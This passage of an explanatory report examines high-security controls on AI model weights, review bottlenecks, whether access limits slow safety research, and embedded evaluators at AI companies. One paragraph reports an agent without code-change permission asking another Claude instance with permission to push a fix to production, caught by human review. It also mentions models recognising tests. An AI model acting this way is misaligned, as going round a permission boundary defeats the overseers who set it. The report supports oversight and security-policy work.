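A company that can't adopt strict security today could still prepare for it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that developing the necessary tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until the need is clear. He also warns that a company that invests heavily is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, so he wants the US government to lead the work.

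The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to Security Level 5 quickly when they need to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, stresses that they should stay productive at that level and lists building prototypes as one of the group's four steps. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a company can't add secure buildings, suitable chips and trained staff at short notice, so one that waits until the danger is obvious may have to choose between working without protection and stopping work.

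Early trials also give a company time to solve small problems, such as what to do about remote work. A company testing an isolated network could still allow remote work while it tries out secure offices closer to where employees live. If it had to isolate its network during an emergency, it would probably just ban remote work.

Building a prototype takes engineers away from fixing weaknesses in the systems the company uses now, and Anthropic postponed its own project for this reason. A prototype may also leave out the hardest work. Nevo recommends beginning with small facilities that run models but don't pretrain them, followed by full-scale ones costing tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic is also starting with inference. Starting this way makes sense for testing the security technology, but it delays finding out how much research slows down.

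According to the SL5 team's listing at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the team is working with frontier companies on mock SL5 data centres, and possible projects include measuring researchers' productivity on isolated networks. The team doesn't appear to have published any results.

A useful trial would give comparable research problems to teams inside and outside the secure environment. It would need to run long enough for people to learn the new tools, and to record which experiments they decided not to try and how long the others took. Recruiting volunteers who like security work would make the environment look better than it is.

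### How AI agents change the cost

AI agents cope with delays better than people do. An agent doesn't get bored during a four-hour review or lose track of 14 experiments, and it can write all 13 branches of the batch described earlier. The company also pays little while an agent waits.

The research still has to wait for review, however, and the same delay slows it by a larger factor when coding is faster. If a person takes two hours to write an experiment that runs for ten minutes, a four-hour review makes the cycle nearly three times as long. If an agent writes it in five minutes, the review makes the cycle 17 times as long, so a company that automates everything except approval will be limited mainly by approval time.

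Anthropic has run into this with ordinary code. According to Clinton, once most developers were running several agents at a time, the company could move only as fast as people could review the results. In the earlier example, 1,000 researchers submitted 10,000 jobs a day, software approved 95%, and 21 staff reviewed the rest. If the number of jobs grew eightfold, as the amount of code did, and software still approved 95%, the review would need 167 staff. To keep the staff at 21, software would have to approve about 99.4%.

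Waiting times can rise much faster than the number of requests. In a standard model of a queue with one reviewer, where requests arrive at random and reviews vary in length,

*average time to approval = average review time ÷ (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)*.

If a review takes ten minutes on average and the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, the average request takes 50 minutes, including the wait. With 20% more requests, the reviewer is busy 96% of the time, and the average rises to just over four hours. With 25% more, the backlog keeps growing. A larger team sharing one queue would have shorter waits at the same workload, but it would also fall behind once requests exceeded its capacity.

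A review backlog can stop work. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them, and each one that its automated system flagged needed a human decision. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process. Anthropic was checking for faulty tasks, not theft, but a review system for jobs on protected weights could fail in the same way.

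AI reviewers can take over much of this work. Clinton says Anthropic's AI reviewers now leave substantive comments on 54% of code changes, up from 16%. He estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Teams can also approve their own projects if Claude rates the security risk as low. During a trial period for new AI reviewers, a person approves their comments and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. After that, people check a sample of automated approvals, with more attention to the riskier ones.

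An AI could also approve routine requests for protected models, with a sample of its decisions checked later. But finding a mistake at that point wouldn't undo a theft of the weights, so AI approval is most suitable for jobs that can return only a small, fixed amount of data.

Agents may also create a need for new controls. Clinton describes an agent that investigated failures at Anthropic but had no permission to change code. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance that had permission and asked it to put a fix into production. A human review caught the attempt. A company that finds such a workaround has to block it or add another check, which may slow agents doing legitimate work.

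Isolated networks also cut researchers off from the many AI tools that run on another company's servers. At their fourth level and above, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that don't run locally. An AI company can run its own models inside the network, but its staff would lose outside products unless the suppliers agreed to install them there. The more researchers depend on such tools, the more productivity they would lose.

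Thiergart and colleagues designed their draft standard mainly for a company that is close to automating AI research. They expect such a company's best models to be worth more for internal research than for serving customers. The company would therefore lose less revenue by cutting outside connections, but each hour of delay to its research would do more harm. The draft avoids some of this delay by letting agents experiment outside the weight enclaves, but an agent would still have to wait for approval to run new code on the protected model itself.

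## Whether the restrictions slow safety research more than capabilities research

Restricted access delays everyone who works with a protected model, but perhaps not equally. Safety researchers look for dangerous behaviour in models and ways to prevent it, while capabilities researchers try to make models more capable. If safety research depends more on direct access to the strongest models, the same rules will slow it more.

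Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, warned that overly strict limits on access could delay safety research at a critical time. If current models are fairly harmless and later ones are not, now may be the critical period for studying them. They added that experts lacked data on the effects of different kinds of access, and that earlier work had focused on the public and neglected people inside companies. No company appears to have published data on how its restrictions affect each kind of research.

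### Redwood Research's breakdown

In an October 2025 post, Redwood Research guessed that 90% of company researchers who fine-tune models have raw access to the weights, but this figure doesn't separate safety from capabilities work. The post is more useful on what each type of project needs, because Redwood considers which projects could continue if researchers lost direct access to "dangerous" weights. It suggests defining these as the weights of any model more capable than those available at the time.

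| Type of project | Access that Redwood Research thinks is enough | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithms and environments | A training interface like Tinker | Capabilities |
| How training affects a model's personality | A training interface like Tinker | Often safety |
| Performance engineering | Usually early checkpoints | Capabilities |
| Pretraining | Mostly small models | Capabilities |
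| New optimizers | Small models or early checkpoints | Capabilities |
| Quantization (storing weights in fewer bits) | Perhaps the same, but possibly the final model | Capabilities |
| Interpretability | Detailed access to the strongest models | Often safety |

Redwood Research did not label the projects by purpose, so the last column is an interpretation. The rest of the table is an informed guess from outside the companies, not based on a count of projects. But it gives the main reason to think safety research loses more, which is that the work that clearly needs the strongest models' weights is often safety work.

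Some of the other rows could change. Redwood Research is relaxed about pretraining partly because much of a model's ability may come from reinforcement learning, which would make pretrained models less dangerous. If pretrained models are dangerous as well, pretraining researchers will lose access too.

The post concludes that most research and engineering at AI companies could plausibly be done without access to the weights of powerful models, and that restricting access would be a big gain even if 10% of researchers still needed them. Whether the restrictions slow safety research more than capabilities research depends on who those 10% are. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety, and that 40 safety researchers and 60 capabilities researchers need the weights. Strict rules would then obstruct 40% of the safety researchers and less than 7% of the others. Capabilities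 teams would still make more complaints, so a manager who only counted complaints could miss the difference.

### What 66 safety papers used

The figure of 40 is invented, but there is some evidence on how common interpretability is in safety research. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a study published with GovAI, examined the access that safety researchers had used. They divided it into five categories:

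- **Sampling:** getting answers from a model, and sometimes the probabilities behind them.
- **Fine-tuning:** using a standard method or the researcher's own loss function.
- **Inspecting:** reading weights, activations or gradients.
- **Modifying:** changing the model's internals while it runs.
- **Meta:** getting information and material such as training data, earlier checkpoints, or related models of different sizes.

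In April 2023 they collected safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added relevant papers that cited those papers. They sorted the resulting 66 papers by field and by how the researchers had accessed the models.

| Field | Own organisation's model | API | Open model | Several of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
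| Alignment (making models follow their users' wishes) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Robustness (resistance to attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| All | 32 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 66 |

Interpretability accounts for 38% of the papers. None of the interpretability or alignment papers relied on an API alone, whereas a third of the evaluation papers did. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers involved fine-tuning a model.

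These counts overstate how much safety research needs raw access today. They record the access researchers used, which may be more than they needed. In early 2023, a researcher who wanted to try a new training algorithm had no service like Tinker, but much of the alignment work could probably use one now. The sample also began with papers from AI companies and two specialist safety organisations, so many of its researchers had in-house models to study.

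The study can't show whether safety research needs more access than capabilities research, because it includes no capabilities papers. Published papers would be a poor basis for that comparison anyway, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities work secret.

### Projects that researchers gave up

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 AI researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said access to models strongly influenced which projects they pursued. One said their lab had "settled on other projects" to avoid the limits. Another studied how models respond to fine-tuning, and had to drop a project if there was no practical way to fine-tune a suitable model.

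This is the most direct evidence that limited access changes what safety researchers study, though it concerns outsiders using the commercial services of 2023. Company researchers with a good internal interface would have far more freedom. But access logs would not show any projects they dropped to avoid security hurdles, as NIST staff did with some of their ideas.

Eight interviewees complained about missing information. In one published case, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a kind of training that, according to later evidence, the model had never received. The explanation was useless, although the observations were sound. A company could prevent such mistakes among its own staff by giving them training records without the weights, but it may also restrict those records to protect its methods.

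One interviewee said that for interpretability research "you'd need everything", including full access to the code. Another thought researchers could map which parts of a model cause a behaviour without seeing the numbers, much as today's remote interpretability systems allow. Bucknall and Trager make the same distinction in their taxonomy, since a researcher can switch off part of a model without reading its values.

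### What text alone can establish

Much safety research only examines behaviour, which is the best reason to doubt that restrictions hurt it badly. Researchers who test whether a model lies or helps with a dangerous request can usually work through a shared inference server.

Michaelov and colleagues set out how far such research can go with a closed model that returns only text. It can prove that a behaviour exists, since one transcript of a model sabotaging a task shows that the model can do so. Claims about how a model behaves in general, or how it compares with another, are reliable only if the researcher can solve three problems:

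1. **Versions change.** The provider may update or withdraw the model. Accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models.
2. **The model is part of a larger system.** Hidden instructions, filters or web search may cause a behaviour that the researcher attributes to the model.
3. **Text leaves out information.** To estimate how confident a model is in a medical diagnosis, most methods need the probabilities of its possible answers. Asking the model for them in words is no substitute, because it can't read its own probabilities.

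A company can largely solve all three problems for its own staff without giving them the weights. An internal interface can keep old checkpoints available, run a model without the surrounding product, and return probabilities to researchers who need them. Outside researchers still face these problems because they use a product that its provider can change at any time.

Another reason safety research may need deeper access is that researchers often want to show that a model won't do something, and no number of harmless answers can rule out a rare dangerous one. Good answers are enough proof for capabilities researchers, who usually want to show that a model can do something. Evidence from inside the model might help safety researchers, though one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees was fairly confident in 2023 that no interpretability method could yet support confident claims about safety.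 Bucknall and Trager also warned that behavioural tests might be insufficient for future models.

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds objections to testing only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI companies, says tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Earlier checkpoints and monitoring records would help with these problems,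 and an interface could provide both.

### Whether findings on open models carry over

In 2023, many safety researchers thought they could not learn what they needed from models that anyone can download. If they could, restrictions on a company's best models would hardly matter. Seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear in large models but not in small ones. One gave the example of telling a model that *x* and *y* stand for certain words and then continuing the conversation with the letters. GPT-4 handled this easily, while an open model with 20 billion weights struggled, so there was little point in looking inside the open model for the mechanism.

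That example is now dated, because today's open-weight models are far stronger than the ones the interviewees had. For instance, a safety researcher can train Kimi K3.1 Pro through Tinker. The objection still applies to abilities that appear first in the newest closed models. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a model's internal state and performance can both change abruptly even when developers only add more training data from similar sources, so a small gap between two models doesn't guarantee that they work alike.

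Whether a stand-in is good enough also depends on the research question. Researchers can use an open model to study how to build a lie detector, and the method may well transfer to the protected model. The finished detector won't, because its parameters are fitted to the open model's activations, so researchers have to retrain it on the protected model and check that it works there. To determine whether a particular model is safe to release, they have to study that model itself.

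Capabilities researchers have the same difficulty, since a new training recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one. But the company will train a large model anyway, and the approved code for that run can include the new recipe. A safety team that wants to repeat its experiment at full scale usually has to request separate access and computing power.

Interpretability researchers may have lost less than this suggests. In 2023 most of them studied tiny models, some with a single layer, because their methods took too much computing power to run on the largest ones. Better access would not have helped them much. Access rules become a more serious obstacle as the methods improve enough to use on frontier models.

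### Why capabilities research could lose as much

Redwood Research's breakdown may also underestimate how much access capabilities teams need. Work on speed, new architectures and faults that appear at full scale is hard to do through an interface. A capabilities team that runs dozens of quick experiments a day would lose more time waiting for approval than a safety team running a few long evaluations.

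The company can shorten the wait for safety teams by having their requests reviewed first. In the earlier example, a single reviewer spends ten minutes on an average request and is busy 96% of the time, so approval takes 250 minutes on average. If a tenth of the requests come from safety teams and the reviewer always takes those first, the standard formula for such queues gives an average of about 21 minutes for safety requests and 276 minutes for all others. The other teams wait only slightly longer because safety requests are a small share of the total.

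Giving safety researchers priority in the queue doesn't help if the interface lacks an operation they need. It also gives other teams a reason to describe their work as safety research, which is easy for projects such as making a model follow instructions more reliably. And a company under commercial pressure could put its next product first instead.

In the best-documented case so far, capabilities research lost staff when some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to help with Anthropic's security effort in spring 2026. But that was a temporary transfer, so it doesn't show which researchers the new access rules slow down.

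### Safety tests with a deadline

Delay can also affect the two kinds of research differently. A slower capabilities experiment postpones an improvement, but if a safety test isn't finished by a model's release date, the company may release the model without the result.

Suppose a safety team has ten working days with a finished model and wants to run the 40 quick experiments from the earlier example. If each needs a four-hour review, the team will finish only about 20. A company could prevent this by delaying the release or by using an early checkpoint to approve the team's code in advance.

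Anthropic described a problem of this kind in its February 2026 safety roadmap. The company planned to use interpretability in its alignment assessments, which look for undesirable behaviour in new models, but warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's initial release. It was moderately confident of achieving the interpretability part of the assessment goal and highly confident of achieving the rest.

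The roadmap doesn't cite access controls as a reason for its warning. New interpretability tools may have to be trained for each model, and researchers and computing power may be scarce, so the warning would make sense even if every researcher could read the weights. It does show that interpretability work had little time to spare even before any further delay. By October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, included such evidence. Tests of its alignment arguments using deliberately misaligned models had been less extensive than planned, and Anthropic again gave no reason.

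### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside safety researchers depend most on what a company chooses to show them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some of these researchers work in the companies' offices as embedded evaluators, with access the public doesn't have.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR. The stated aim was for evaluators to understand Anthropic's systems as well as the company does, without publishing information that could help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

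OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-level" access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR and three other organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the access as much more restricted than Altman promised. Transluce, one of the participants, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

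| Evaluator | What it can use or study | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much like the company's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
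| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many old transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not set out in the published summary of the assessment |
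| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, studied with its own software | It will publish findings as the work progresses |

The details of METR's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI come from OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge.

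Goodfire is the only one of the four whose described task focuses on model internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The project's goals include monitoring and debugging training runs as well as alignment, so it may also help OpenAI build more capable models. Interpretability is therefore hard to count purely as safety research, and any comparison that counts it that way is weaker for it.

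The other evaluators seem to need little raw access to weights. Transluce can query models, review OpenAI's tests and run some of its own, and METR will sample from checkpoints. An interface could support all of this. The scope of the agreement limits these evaluators more than restricted access to weights does. Transluce can ask for further access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and must also approve the staff who take part.

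A secure environment for weights wouldn't settle what evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, though they can't check it.

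According to Apollo Research's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, its evaluators at OpenAI also can't publish what an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as essential to the agreement. Transluce has a comparable right and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

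Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Access for outsiders also takes work to maintain. A commenter on the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who hints at a confidentiality agreement, recalls that keeping a model available to METR under proper access control took a lot of effort while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems. This is one person's account, but it fits with how a special route for a few safety researchers generally breaks more easily than one the whole company uses. If evaluators used the same interface as staff, engineers would have a stronger reason to keep it running.

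### What data would settle the question

Strict controls on access to weights probably slow interpretability research on the newest models more than they slow most capabilities research, unless the company builds a good interface for interpretability work. Nothing published shows that the controls would slow safety teams more than other teams in behavioural testing or fine-tuning.

A company could answer this question largely from records it already has or could easily start keeping. For each experiment, it would need the project's purpose (safety or capabilities), the model, the access requested, and the time from the first draft of the code to a usable result. Someone outside the research team should classify the purpose, because researchers may disagree about what counts as safety work.

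The company could then introduce a restriction in some teams before others and compare how much safety and capabilities teams slow down. Suppose safety experiments go from one day to two, while capabilities experiments go from three days to four and a half. The safety teams slow down more, because their experiments take twice as long while capabilities experiments take one and a half times as long, even though the capabilities teams lose more hours per experiment. Teams that haven't yet received the restriction would show how much of the change in speed would have happened anyway, for example because of better AI agents.

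Measuring only how much the restrictions slow research would miss some of the damage, so the company would also have to count safety tests that weren't ready by a release date and regularly ask researchers which projects they had dropped or moved to a weaker model. To check whether the weaker model was good enough, the company could repeat a random sample of the moved experiments on the protected model and see how often the conclusions changed.

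OpenAI's pilot may provide some data of this kind. Transluce has said it will publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Six weeks of work by one outside team can't show how restrictions affect a company's own researchers, but a company could publish the same information about its safety and capabilities teams.
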